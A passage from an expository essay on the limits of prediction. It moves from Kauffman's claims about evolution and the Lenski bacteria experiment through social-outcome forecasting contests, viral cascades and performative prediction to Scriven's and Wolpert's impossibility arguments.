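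Kauffman also argues that the universe is too small to try everything. A protein of 200 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, can have about 10²⁶⁰ sequences. In *The World Is Not a Theorem*, Kauffman and Roli (2021) imagine all 10⁸⁰ particles in the universe each making a new protein every 10⁻⁴³ seconds. They say making every sequence once would take 10³⁷ times the age of the universe, but their figures give about 10¹²⁰ times, which strengthens the argument.

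The calculation shows that history matters, because which proteins exist depends on which ones came before, but it doesn't show that there is no law. Rule 30 is fixed, yet a ring of 1,000 cells running it has about 10³⁰¹ possible states and could visit only a tiny fraction of them in the time available. Longo and colleagues accept a similar point about glass, which settles into one of many possible arrangements but can be described without new variables.

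### Can an algorithm list the uses of a screwdriver?

In *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, Kauffman (2013) bases the claim that functions can't be listed on a comparison with a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. He argues that its uses are indefinite in number and, unlike the whole numbers, have no natural order, so no algorithm can list them all. In evolution, any molecule in a bacterium may likewise turn out to have a new use, so no algorithm can list its possible functions either. Beckage and colleagues therefore call evolution "non-algorithmic".

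The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises. Networks of points and lines have no natural order and there are infinitely many of them, but a program can list every finite one by going through those with one point, then two, and so on. A program can even list all the programs that eventually stop, although the halting problem is undecidable. It runs more and more programs side by side and writes down each one when it stops.

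A program could also print every possible English text in order of length. The list would include every use of a screwdriver that anyone will ever describe in English. It would be useless because nearly all of it would be nonsense, and nobody has a program that picks out the genuine uses. To prove that no such program can exist, we would need an exact definition of a genuine use. Kauffman defines a part's function as the effect that helps keep the whole organism in existence, but this definition is too loose for such a proof.

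Kauffman and Roli extend the argument to mathematics. They argue that an object's uses don't form a set because we can't prove what those uses are, and that no mathematics based on sets can therefore describe the emergence of new functions. In their view, this rules out even ordinary numbers. But a collection can be a set even if nobody knows what is in it. Mathematicians don't know whether any odd number is perfect (equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, like 6 = 1 + 2 + 3), yet the odd perfect numbers form a set, which may be empty.

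They are also unclear about what kind of impossibility they mean. The paper says they are "clearly referring to human impossibility". But in the published peer review of *The World Is Not a Theorem*, they replied to a reviewer's question by saying they thought the obstacle was "ontological", meaning that it lies in the world rather than in our knowledge.

The claim about human knowledge is much easier to defend. *Biocosmology* (2022), which shares Kauffman's framework, treats governing laws as a pragmatic impossibility "at the very least" and notes that some people go further. Nobody has a method for predicting which new functions will matter in a million years, or seems close to finding one.

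Kauffman adds that we can't assign probabilities to future exaptations, because we don't know all the possible outcomes. This is true of particular exaptations that nobody has thought of, but we can sometimes estimate the chance that something new will turn up. Suppose an ecologist has trapped 1,000 insects, and 50 of them are each the only member of their species in the catch. A standard estimate is that the next insect has about a 5% chance (50 in 1,000) of belonging to a species not yet caught. The estimate doesn't tell us what that species will be like, and it assumes that the insects keep coming from the same mixture of species, which evolution can change.

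### Twelve populations of bacteria

Evolution is at least partly predictable if separate populations facing the same conditions independently evolve similar traits. Longo and colleagues themselves mention that octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved eyes that work like cameras. But people choose such examples after the fact, and it is hard to count the cases in which nothing similar evolved twice. An experiment with many populations from the same ancestor is a fairer test.

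In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population to a fresh flask with a little glucose. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations.

Much of the evolution that followed was the same in all twelve populations. Every population lost the ability to grow on the sugar ribose within 2,000 generations. *Tempo and mode of genome evolution in a 50,000-generation experiment* (Tenaillon et al., 2016) reports that, in the populations that kept a normal mutation rate, about half of the mutations that altered proteins fell in 57 genes, about 2% of the coding DNA.

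Fitness was even more regular. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, measured it by letting evolved bacteria compete with their ancestor. After 50,000 generations, the evolved bacteria grew about 70% faster on average. The rise in average fitness w over t generations followed a simple curve with two constants, a and b:

w = (1 + bt)ᵃ

Because *a* is well below 1, fitness keeps rising but ever more slowly. When the researchers fitted the curve to only the first 20,000 generations, it predicted the next 30,000 well, a span of more than twelve years.

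The flasks had always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to grow on it. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) describes restarting that population from frozen samples of different ages. The ability evolved again mostly in bacteria from samples taken after generation 20,000, so it seems to have depended on earlier mutations.

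This was the kind of change that Kauffman describes. The bacteria already had a gene for bringing citrate into the cell, but used it only without oxygen. An accidental copy of the gene landed beside a genetic switch that works when oxygen is present, which gave the gene a new use. Yet biologists could have listed this possibility in 1988, since they knew that the flask contained citrate and that the bacteria couldn't eat it. They couldn't predict which population would gain this ability, or when.

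How readily bacteria evolve to use citrate depends on the conditions. Van Hofwegen and colleagues (2016) selected directly for growth on citrate and obtained 46 separate citrate-using strains, some within 12 to 100 generations. Evolution is also much easier to predict in a flask with constant conditions and no predators than in a forest.

### Next year's influenza

Influenza is a harder test because the virus evolves in the wild, under pressure from its hosts' immunity. Health authorities must choose vaccine strains months before the season begins, so even a one-year forecast would help.

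In *Predicting evolution from the shape of genealogical trees*, Neher, Russell and Shraiman (2014) predicted which strains of H3N2 influenza would give rise to the next season's strains. They built a family tree from the genetic sequences of recent viruses and looked for parts that had branched rapidly, a sign that those viruses were spreading well. Their predictions were informative in 16 of 19 years and close to the best possible in about 30% of cases.

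Some of this success may not come from foreseeing how the virus will evolve. *Limited predictability of amino acid substitutions in seasonal influenza viruses* (Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues, 2021) tested ways to predict which individual mutations would take over. The best predictor was how common a mutation already was, as we would expect if chance alone decided, since a mutation carried by 30% of viruses would then take over about 30% of the time. The branching measure barely helped with individual mutations. It still picked good strains, apparently because it favours viruses close to the average of the current population, which tend to resemble future viruses more than a randomly chosen strain does.

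Kauffman's argument doesn't explain the failures here, because the virus doesn't need a new function. It only has to keep changing its surface proteins, and biologists can list every possible single mutation in them. Chance mutations and poor data on people's immunity are more likely causes.

### Are societies the hardest to predict?

Beckage and colleagues expect coarse-graining to work best for first-order systems and to lose the most information in human societies. They don't measure this loss for any system, and it isn't obvious how to compare it across systems. The 2011 paper acknowledges that there may be no general theory of when coarse-graining helps in ecology.

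The examples we have don't follow the ranking. Rule 30 has fixed rules, yet nobody has found a coarse-graining for it. The atmosphere obeys fixed physical laws, but forecasters can't predict its daily state beyond about two weeks. By contrast, a two-constant curve predicted the average fitness of evolving bacteria for over a decade. Comparing an average with a daily state is unfair, but anyone testing the ranking would first have to decide which questions about a gas, a forest and a city are equally difficult.

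Beckage and colleagues also conjecture in the 2011 paper that forecasts get worse as a system becomes more complex, but only up to a threshold, which may be quite low. This fits poorly with the ranking, because if ecosystems are already past the threshold, the extra complexity of societies wouldn't make them any harder to predict.

Foresight can even make people easier to predict. A railway timetable, for example, is a forecast of where thousands of people and machines will be next Tuesday, and it works because the people who run the trains follow it.

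## How much of social life has proved predictable

We can use a railway timetable to predict where crowds will be, but not which passengers will lose their jobs next year. Social scientists have had mostly modest results in forecasting individual lives and the success of individual songs and messages. A forecast can be weak for several reasons, and we can't tell them apart from its final score alone.

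### Three ways to score zero

A forecast's average squared error, as explained earlier, is the irreducible error plus the amount by which the method falls short of the best possible predictor. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, call this shortfall learning error and note that it can be split further. Write m for the best possible predictor, f* for the best one that the chosen type of model can express, and f̂ for the one that researchers actually get from their data. For linear models,

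E[(f̂ − m)²] = E[(f* − m)²] + E[(f̂ − f*)²]

Here E[(f* − m)²] is the approximation error, which comes from using the wrong type of model, and E[(f̂ − f*)²] is the estimation error, which comes from having too little data. (With other types of model, an extra term can appear.)

Social scientists often report R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that does no better than predicting the average for everyone. Each kind of error can produce a score of zero by itself. If the outcome is a coin toss unrelated to the inputs, all the error is irreducible. If the outcome is high at both ends of a scale and low in the middle, a straight line may do no better than the average, although a curve would predict the outcome perfectly. And if the outcome depends irregularly on the exact combination of 30 yes-or-no answers, there are over a billion combinations to learn, so a sample of 2,000 people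 is almost useless for predicting the next person's outcome.

Researchers can find out which kind of learning error is present by enlarging the sample, which reduces estimation error, or by trying a different type of model, which may reduce approximation error.

Despite its name, computational irreducibility would also show up as learning error. For example, someone who knows rule 30's starting row but has no time to run the rule makes this kind of error.

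### The Fragile Families Challenge

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, describe a contest to predict outcomes for American families. A long-running study had followed children born in large cities around 2000, with interviews at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. Contestants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families. They also saw six outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict them for the other half. The outcomes were the child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance), whether the household was evicted or suffered material hardship, and whether the main carer was laid off or took part in job training.

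Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. The best R² was about 0.2 for material hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is about 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average for every family, and with an R² of 0.05 it is 2.5% smaller.

A simple benchmark did almost as well as the best entries and beat many of the others. It used four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome, or something close to it, measured when the child was 9. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites later studies in which a single variable, or facts about a person's neighbourhood or district, predicted about as well as complex models.

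R² is harder to interpret for yes-or-no outcomes. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that the scores for layoffs and evictions are hard to compare because 21% of the carers in the training data had been laid off, while only 6% of the families had been evicted. A forecast that nobody will be evicted would be right for 94% of such families and still have an R² slightly below zero.

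The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and averaging them hardly helped. Every team also failed to predict the same few families, so one team's poor choice of model can't explain the result. But all the teams learned from the same 2,121 families and the same survey questions, so they may have shared errors due to a small sample or missing information. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists small samples, inherent unpredictability and incomplete theories of child development among the explanations that researchers proposed.

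### What the survey missed

Lundberg and colleagues went back to 40 of the families to ask about the children's grades. They deliberately chose many children whose grades were far from what the best model had predicted, and didn't tell the main interviewer which ones.

Some children's lives changed after the last survey used for prediction, at age 9, so the surveys could not have recorded those changes. A boy the researchers call Charles attended an online school and normally did well. In the term for which his grades were predicted, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games, and his grade average was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. Another child, Bella, began to struggle at school after her father died and her mother became depressed.

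In other cases, the survey could have included a relevant question but didn't. Lola did better than predicted (3.75 instead of 3.04), perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning while her mother was in trouble. Other questions had answer options that were too coarse. Hennessey had said at age 9 that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option. That answer didn't distinguish a distant relationship from one in which her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

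All of these are sources of irreducible error, given the survey's questions. The interviews can't show how much each contributes, because the researchers picked unusual cases and people can usually find some explanation for a bad term. But they suggest that no short list of extra questions would have solved the problem, since what mattered differed from family to family. Adding thousands of questions to reduce the irreducible error can increase the learning error, because even 12,942 yes-or-no variables have 2¹²⁹⁴² possible combinations.

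### Do more models or more people help?

Prediction was also poor across a much larger set of outcomes than these six. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected method did no better than predicting the average. The complex procedure typically raised R² by only 0.01 over a model with a single variable.

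Some outcomes were much easier to predict, including household income (0.53) and whether the child's biological parents were married to each other (0.63). The child's height also scored about 0.62, but the child's sex and height at age 9 were enough to reach that score. Running all the models took 959 hours of computing, or about 40 days on one machine, so a lack of computing power didn't limit these methods. But the sample was small, and Cantrell and colleagues didn't test language models or other recent methods.

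Government registers cover far more people. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues used Danish records of health, education, work, income and addresses to train a neural network called life2vec. It treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. They report that life2vec beat the best existing models "by a wide margin" at predicting early death and aspects of personality.

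This result is compatible with that of the Fragile Families Challenge. Early death differs from a teenager's grades because it is closely related to age and illness, which the registers record. The scores also measure different things. For deaths, Savcisens and colleagues measured how well the model sorted people into two groups, and a model can score much higher than other models on this and still often be wrong.

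A Dutch contest provides a fairer test of whether more data helps. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, report how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Some used registers of the whole population, and others used a much smaller survey. The contest scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted parents who did have a child) with recall (the share of actual new parents whom the model identified):

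F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes for training | About 4 million | 987 |
| Precision of the best model | 55% | 91% |
| Recall of the best model | 64% | 66% |
| F1 of the best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Estimated ceiling for F1 | 0.88–0.96 | 0.86–0.94 |

New parents were more common in the survey than in the registers, which made a high F1 score easier to reach with the survey data. After Sivak and colleagues corrected for this, the survey's score fell to 0.63, still no worse than the registers' score. The survey had asked people whether and when they intended to have children. A model that used only their answers scored 0.64 before the correction, and most of the contestants' survey models did not beat it.

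The contest also helps to separate the causes of error. Beyond about 100,000 people, more training data barely improved the best register model, so a shortage of people wasn't its main problem. Changing the type of model didn't help either. A version of life2vec and a fine-tuned language model both scored 0.57, slightly below an ordinary method based on decision trees. The most likely remaining causes are missing information and chance.

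Sivak and colleagues estimated the role of chance by simulating people whose age, partnership status and intentions were fully known. Couples who wanted a child tried every month, with realistic odds of conception and miscarriage, and a few other couples had a child because contraception failed. The ceiling is the score of a model given all the information about these people except the outcomes of chance events. It is lower if contraceptive failure causes more of the births, so the table gives ranges.

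The real ceiling could be lower, because the simulation leaves out the luck in meeting a partner or losing a job. It could also be a little higher, because genetic or medical data might predict some of what the simulation treats as chance. Either way, biological luck accounts for only part of the gap between the best models and a perfect score.

### Have language models raised the ceiling?

Some recent language models predict lives better than earlier methods. *LifeSentence* (2026) reports that a model trained on long-running surveys correctly predicted both a person's next major life event and their age when it happened in 35.3% of cases, about three times the rate of the next-best deep-learning model. But the next event may be finishing school, which is easier to predict because most people do it at a similar age. All the models in the comparison did worse for people in their twenties,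 when lives change most.

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) tested Chiron, a model trained on human behaviour, in 29 domains. Its mean accuracy was 0.50, compared with 0.42 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.40 for Claude Opus 5.5, two general-purpose language models. In the four domains left out of Chiron's prediction training, its lead over GPT-6 Sol shrank to 0.02 (0.39 against 0.37). Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from training on examples of the same kinds of behaviour it was tested on.

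These scores measure performance, which a better model can raise without changing the ceiling. Raising the ceiling takes new information, because it depends on the inputs. Language models may help by using material that ordinary statistics can't easily handle. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that childhood essays by Britons born in 1958 predicted cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. There is still no good evidence that larger datasets or language models have made specific events in a person's life, such as a birth or a layoff, much more predictable several years ahead.

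### The same songs in eight worlds

Researchers can rerun a small market to see how much of the outcome was luck, which they can't do with a family's life. For *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website, the Music Lab, where more than 14,000 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. In one group, visitors couldn't see what others had chosen. In the other eight, called "worlds", they saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

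All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, yet different songs became hits. "Lockdown" ranked 26th among visitors who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another. Still, the best songs, as judged by the independent choices, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. When the site listed the songs in order of popularity, which made other people's choices more influential, the results became more unequal and harder to predict.

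The likely explanation is that a few early downloads, which depended partly on who happened to arrive first, made a song look popular and so attracted more. A small lead could then grow, as a small measurement error does in a chaotic system.

Rerunning the market measures luck without any forecasting model. Suppose a song's success is S₁ = q + e₁ in one world and S₂ = q + e₂ in another, where q is its average success over all possible worlds and e₁ and e₂ are independent luck. The two successes vary together only because of q, so if luck varies equally in both worlds,

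correlation of S₁ and S₂ = Var(q) / Var(S)

This is also the highest R² anyone could reach by predicting success from the songs themselves. If songs' success in one world has a correlation of 0.6 with their success in another, no analysis of melody or lyrics can explain more than 60% of the variation, however much data or computing power the analyst has. We can only guess how far the best models of the Fragile Families data are from their ceiling, because we can't rerun the families' lives to see how much the outcomes would vary.

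The measurement depends on what stays the same between worlds. A forecaster who also knew each visitor's taste and time of arrival might do better, so some of what looks like luck may be missing information. Unknown bands on a website without advertising are also an unusual market. A record company that promotes one song heavily may make that song's success easier to predict.

### Why some posts spread

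Messages spread through a social network in much the same way as hit songs. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how many times Twitter users would repost a message, using only facts available before it was sent. They had 852 million messages containing links, all from February 2015.

The message's content was almost useless for prediction, with an R² below 0.05 even when combined with how well the same link had done before. Basic facts about the sender, such as the number of followers, raised R² to nearly 0.2. Adding the sender's past success raised it to 0.42, and to 0.48 for messages with complete data. Past success alone did almost as well as all the features together.

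Martin and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the remaining variation is random. That inference is weak by itself, because their features could all omit the same relevant fact, such as whether a celebrity happened to be online. They therefore also simulated the process in an artificial network of 7 million people. Each person who received an item passed it on to each contact with a fixed probability. They ran 8 billion cascades, repeating each combination of sender and item 1,000 times.

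If all items were equally contagious, a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the starting conditions could reach an R² of about 0.93. If contagiousness varied by just 15% between items, the maximum R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster knew exactly how contagious each item was. This is probably because more contagious items sometimes spread very widely and sometimes die out early, so their final sizes vary enormously. Imperfect knowledge also lowered R² quickly. In one setting with equally contagious items, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error in estimating contagiousness rose from 20% to 30%.

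The simulations show that the observed R² of 0.48 could be close to the limit on prediction, but they don't establish this, because real people don't pass on messages with a fixed probability and R² depends heavily on a few huge cascades.

Forecasting becomes much easier once a cascade has started. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) examines whether a cascade that has reached a given size will double, which about half of them do. *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (2026) reports that, after three hours of observation, some models predict a cascade's size almost perfectly at a horizon of 4 hours but much less accurately at 24 hours. These forecasts are useful for choosing which post to promote, but not for learning how to write a popular one.

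Scores of this kind can also overstate a forecaster's skill. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) gives the example of the h-index, a measure of a scientist's citations that can only stay the same or rise. A forecast of next year's h-index will be accurate even if the forecaster knows nothing about the scientist's future work, because most of that value has already accumulated.

### What is predictable about crowds

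Luck that affects people separately tends to cancel out in totals and averages. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter model that explained only about a third of the variation between individual cascades, although its predictions were almost exactly right on average (an R² of 0.98). Cantrell and colleagues found a much weaker effect of the same kind in survey data, where outcomes that combined several answers had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the rest.

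Adding people up doesn't remove luck that they share. If each person's outcome has variance σ² and any two outcomes have correlation ρ, the average over N people has variance

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

About 15% of the 5.9 million people in the Dutch registers had a child within three years. If each person had a 15% chance, independent of everyone else's outcome, the share would typically differ from 15% by only about 0.015 percentage points. If a recession or a change in housing costs created a correlation of just 0.01 between people's outcomes, the typical difference would be about 3.6 points, and a larger population wouldn't reduce it. Totals are therefore easy to forecast in ordinary years, but the forecasts can be badly wrong when something affects everyone at once.

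Routine makes even individuals predictable over short periods. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (2010), Song, Qu and colleagues studied three months of location records from 50,000 mobile phone users. They estimated that an ideal method could use a person's past movements to predict their location in the next hour about 93% of the time. Guessing that the person would be wherever they were most often found at that hour was right about 70% of the time. But most people spend much of the day at home or at work, so a method can score well and still miss every unusual trip.

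Slow demographic change is predictable because most of the people involved are already alive. Everyone who will be 70 in ten years is 60 now, so a forecaster needs to estimate only deaths and migration. If 90% of a group survive and the forecaster expected 88%, the forecast is only about 2% too low. Births are harder to forecast because they depend on people's decisions, and Sivak and colleagues call future birth rates uncertain in countries where families are already small. A forecast of the number of pensioners in 2050 is therefore much more reliable than a forecast of the number of schoolchildren.

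## Predicting people and agents who respond to the prediction

A published election forecast can change the election, whereas a forecast of how many 70-year-olds there will be in ten years has almost no effect on that number. Some voters may join the side that seems to be winning (the bandwagon effect), and others may rally to the side that is behind (the underdog effect). According to *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910*, researchers still dispute which is the norm.

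In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting could not succeed, because any forecast published with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). Similarly, when a traffic service reports that a road is quiet, drivers may soon fill it. Forecasts can also make themselves true. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore shows it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it.

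### Forecasts that stay true after publication

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a separate paper of the same year, replied that a public forecast can allow for its own effect. Suppose a party's share of the vote is

R(p) = 0.40 + 0.3p

when the published forecast is p. If a pollster publishes 50%, the party gets 55%, and if she publishes 55%, it gets 56.5%. To be right, she needs a forecast for which p = 0.40 + 0.3p. That gives 0.7p = 0.40, or p = 0.571. She publishes 57.1%, voters react, and the party gets 57.1%.

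Such a forecast exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. A party's vote share must lie between 0% and 100%, so the difference R(p) − p is at least zero when p is 0 and at most zero when p is 1. Because the difference is continuous, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true. For several quantities at once, such as prices in many markets, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

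The argument works even if voters react against the forecast. Suppose support is 0.80 − 0.5p, where p is the published forecast. A higher forecast then lowers support, but a forecast of 53.3% is still correct. Morgenstern was wrong to think that a reaction must falsify the forecast, at least when the reaction is continuous.

### When no such forecast exists, or nobody can find it

Suppose a party gets 45% of the vote after any published forecast above 50%, because some supporters then stay at home, and 55% after any other forecast. No number the pollster could publish would be right. It is plausible that the result changes continuously with the forecast when millions of voters each react at a different point, but less so when a headline such as "certain to win" moves many of them at once.

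Choosing the forecast at random makes it accurate by some checks but not others. If the pollster tosses a coin to choose between publishing 49.9% and 50.1%, then over many such elections the average forecast and the average result are both 50%. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that randomised forecasts can pass a set of checks like this one, including checks on subgroups, however abruptly people react. But whenever the pollster publishes 50.1%, the result is 45%, so the forecasts fail a check that looks only at those elections.

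Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster has to know R to calculate it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose voters trust the pollster less than she thinks, and support is really 0.40 + 0.15p. Her forecast of 57.1% then produces 48.6% support, and the party she expected to win may lose. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) finds that, in a model of a whole economy with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. This is true even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

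A forecaster who doesn't know R can publish a forecast, observe the result, and keep using each result as the next forecast. With R(p) = 0.40 + 0.3p, the forecasts go from 50% to 55%, 56.5% and 56.95%, and each is 0.3 times as far from 57.1% as the one before. But if support is R(p) = 1.1 − 1.2p for forecasts in the middle of the range, starting from 45% leads to 56%, then 42.8%, then 58.6%. These forecasts alternate above and below 50%, which would have been correct, and move further from it each time.

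### Performative prediction

Companies that use machine learning follow much the same procedure when they retrain a model on data that the model has already influenced. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a general theory of such predictions and of when retraining settles down. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner state one of its main theorems, in which each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the final model by at most

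εβ/γ

where ε measures how strongly the data shift when the model changes, β how strongly a shift in the data affects the slope of the error, and γ how sharply the error rises away from the best model. If the ratio is below 1, retraining converges. In the election example, with squared error, it is simply 0.3, while in the example that swings out of control it is 1.2.

Retraining may converge on a poor model. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that result from using it. Suppose each of 100 banks suffers a run with exactly the probability that a regulator publishes for it. If the regulator publishes 50% for every bank, about half of them have runs. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and nothing in the data would justify changing them, so they are stable. Yet they don't help anyone tell which banks will have runs, and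 their average squared error is 0.25. Publishing 0% for every bank would have prevented all the runs and been exactly right. Perdomo proves that even forecasts that pass every check of a very demanding kind can explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the largest error of any forecast available.

A published forecast of 100% for every bank would also prove exactly right, and would ruin all of them. Accuracy is therefore a bad goal for a forecaster with this much influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to become more accurate. Learning fits the model to the world as it is, while steering pushes people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. If a new model has an error of 0.20 on today's data but 0.15 once people have reacted to it, steering accounts for the 0.05 improvement.

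Forecasters sometimes want their predictions to be wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that doctors predict an illness in order to prevent it. If a warning leads a patient to get treatment and stay healthy, the forecast was useful even though it was false, and judging the method by accuracy alone would underrate it.

### Rules that fail once someone relies on them

People can also respond to a policy based on a forecast without seeing the forecast. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a rule fitted to past behaviour may stop working when a government starts to use it, because people behaved that way under the old policy and may behave differently under the new one. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

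Suppose firms hire more workers when prices rise faster than they expected, so that

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in percent. If people have expected 2% inflation for years, the records show 5% unemployment in years with 2% inflation and 4% in years with 4%. A government that takes this for a fixed rule might raise inflation permanently to 6%, hoping for 3% unemployment. It gets 3% at first. Once people expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5%, and the country is left with higher inflation.

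The rule failed because it left out expectations, which hardly varied in the old data, so more data from the old regime would not have helped. In the terms used earlier, this is a failure of the model or the data, and an economist who knew how people form expectations could have predicted the failure.

Relying on a model can also make it more accurate. The Black–Scholes–Merton model calculates the price of an option, a contract that lets its owner buy or sell something later at a fixed price. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites work by the sociologists MacKenzie and Millo showing that the model "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved.

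### An agent that does the opposite

The continuity argument fails for a single agent that learns the forecast of its own choice and does something else. An example is a box with a lamp and two buttons, "on" and "off". Someone presses a button to forecast whether the lamp will be on, and the box does the opposite. Nobody, however intelligent, can enter a correct forecast, even though working out what the box will do takes almost no computation. An onlooker who sees which button was pressed can predict the lamp perfectly, as long as the box doesn't react to that second prediction.

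The philosopher Michael Scriven extended this to forecasts that the forecaster keeps secret. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) considers an agent who wants above all to prove a particular forecaster wrong, knows all the information the forecaster is using, and can work out everything it implies before choosing. If the information implies that the agent will choose A, the agent can work this out and choose B. So the information implies either a false forecast or no forecast at all. In a milder example, an insurer refuses to cover a bad driver without explaining why. The driver can infer what the insurer expects, drive more carefully and prove the insurer wrong.

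An agent that can't reproduce the forecast can still choose at random among its n options, and the forecaster is then right one time in n on average. Working out the forecast would let the agent always choose a different option, which is a big advantage over choosing at random when there are two options and a small one when there are a hundred.

Scriven believes that forecasting probabilities doesn't help either. If the forecaster says that the agent will pick from the first half of the options r% of the time, the agent can instead pick from that half (100 − r)% of the time. But this policy is continuous, so by the 1954 argument at least one forecast must be correct, and a forecast of 50% is. To make every forecast wrong, the agent would need a discontinuous policy, such as always picking from the first half after a forecast of 50% or less and never after a higher one.

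The argument about secret forecasts also assumes that the agent can reproduce the forecast in time. A forecaster with one relevant fact that the agent lacks, or with far more computing power, may hold a correct forecast that the agent can't reproduce in time. Scriven allows for the forecaster with an extra fact, and also for a third person who watches both of them, provided the agent doesn't know what that person knows or doesn't care about proving them wrong. An agent can be sure of defeating several forecasters at once only if it has more options than there are forecasters, since their forecasts could otherwise cover every option.

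### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proves a related result about any physical device that predicts, observes or remembers. In his description, the device has a setup, which includes its program, its data and the question put to it, and it reaches a conclusion, which is yes or no. A device can infer a quantity if, for each possible value, there is a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does the quantity have this value?" The answer must be correct in every possible history of the universe in which the device has that setup.

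Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. He proves that two distinguishable devices can't both infer each other's conclusions. If device A can infer B's conclusion, it has a setup for the question "Is B's conclusion yes?", which guarantees that A and B reach the same conclusion. If B can infer A's conclusion, it has a setup for "Is A's conclusion no?", which guarantees that they reach opposite conclusions. Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups can occur together, and then the conclusions would have to be both the same and opposite.

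The proof holds whatever the device's speed or memory and whatever the laws of physics. It applies even to devices more powerful than any Turing machine, in a universe without chaos or quantum chance, and even if someone has programmed the right answer into the device. A similar argument shows that for every device there is some yes-or-no question about the universe that the device can't be guaranteed to answer correctly. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) calls this result the first demon theorem, after the imaginary intellect that Pierre-Simon Laplace thought could calculate the whole future from the present.

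The theorem about pairs forbids only mutual inference, so A may still be able to infer everything B concludes. It also concerns guaranteed answers, a standard that a device that is right 99% of the time doesn't meet (Wolpert treats probabilistic devices separately). For any single quantity, some possible device can infer it. A given device fails on a question about its own answer, which people who forecast harvests or epidemics seldom need to ask.

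### Players who can't learn to predict each other

In *matching pennies*, two players each show heads or tails. Player A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they don't. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) study repeated games of this kind in which neither player knows exactly how much the other values the prizes, which in their example are things like ice cream and crisps.

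Nobody expects either player to foresee a coin toss. Foster and Young ask only that each player's forecast of the other's probabilities should become accurate. To see why this fails, suppose A values a match on heads at 3, a match on tails at 2 and any loss at −1. If A thinks B will show heads with probability q, then

value of heads = 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1
value of tails = −q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 3q

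These are equal only if q is 3/7, or about 0.4286. If A's forecast is 0.43, heads is worth 0.72 and tails 0.71, so a perfectly rational A shows heads for certain. Players base their forecasts on the history of play, and after any given number of rounds there are only finitely many possible histories. If the players' tastes are random draws from a continuous range, the probability that a forecast ever leaves a player exactly indifferent is zero.

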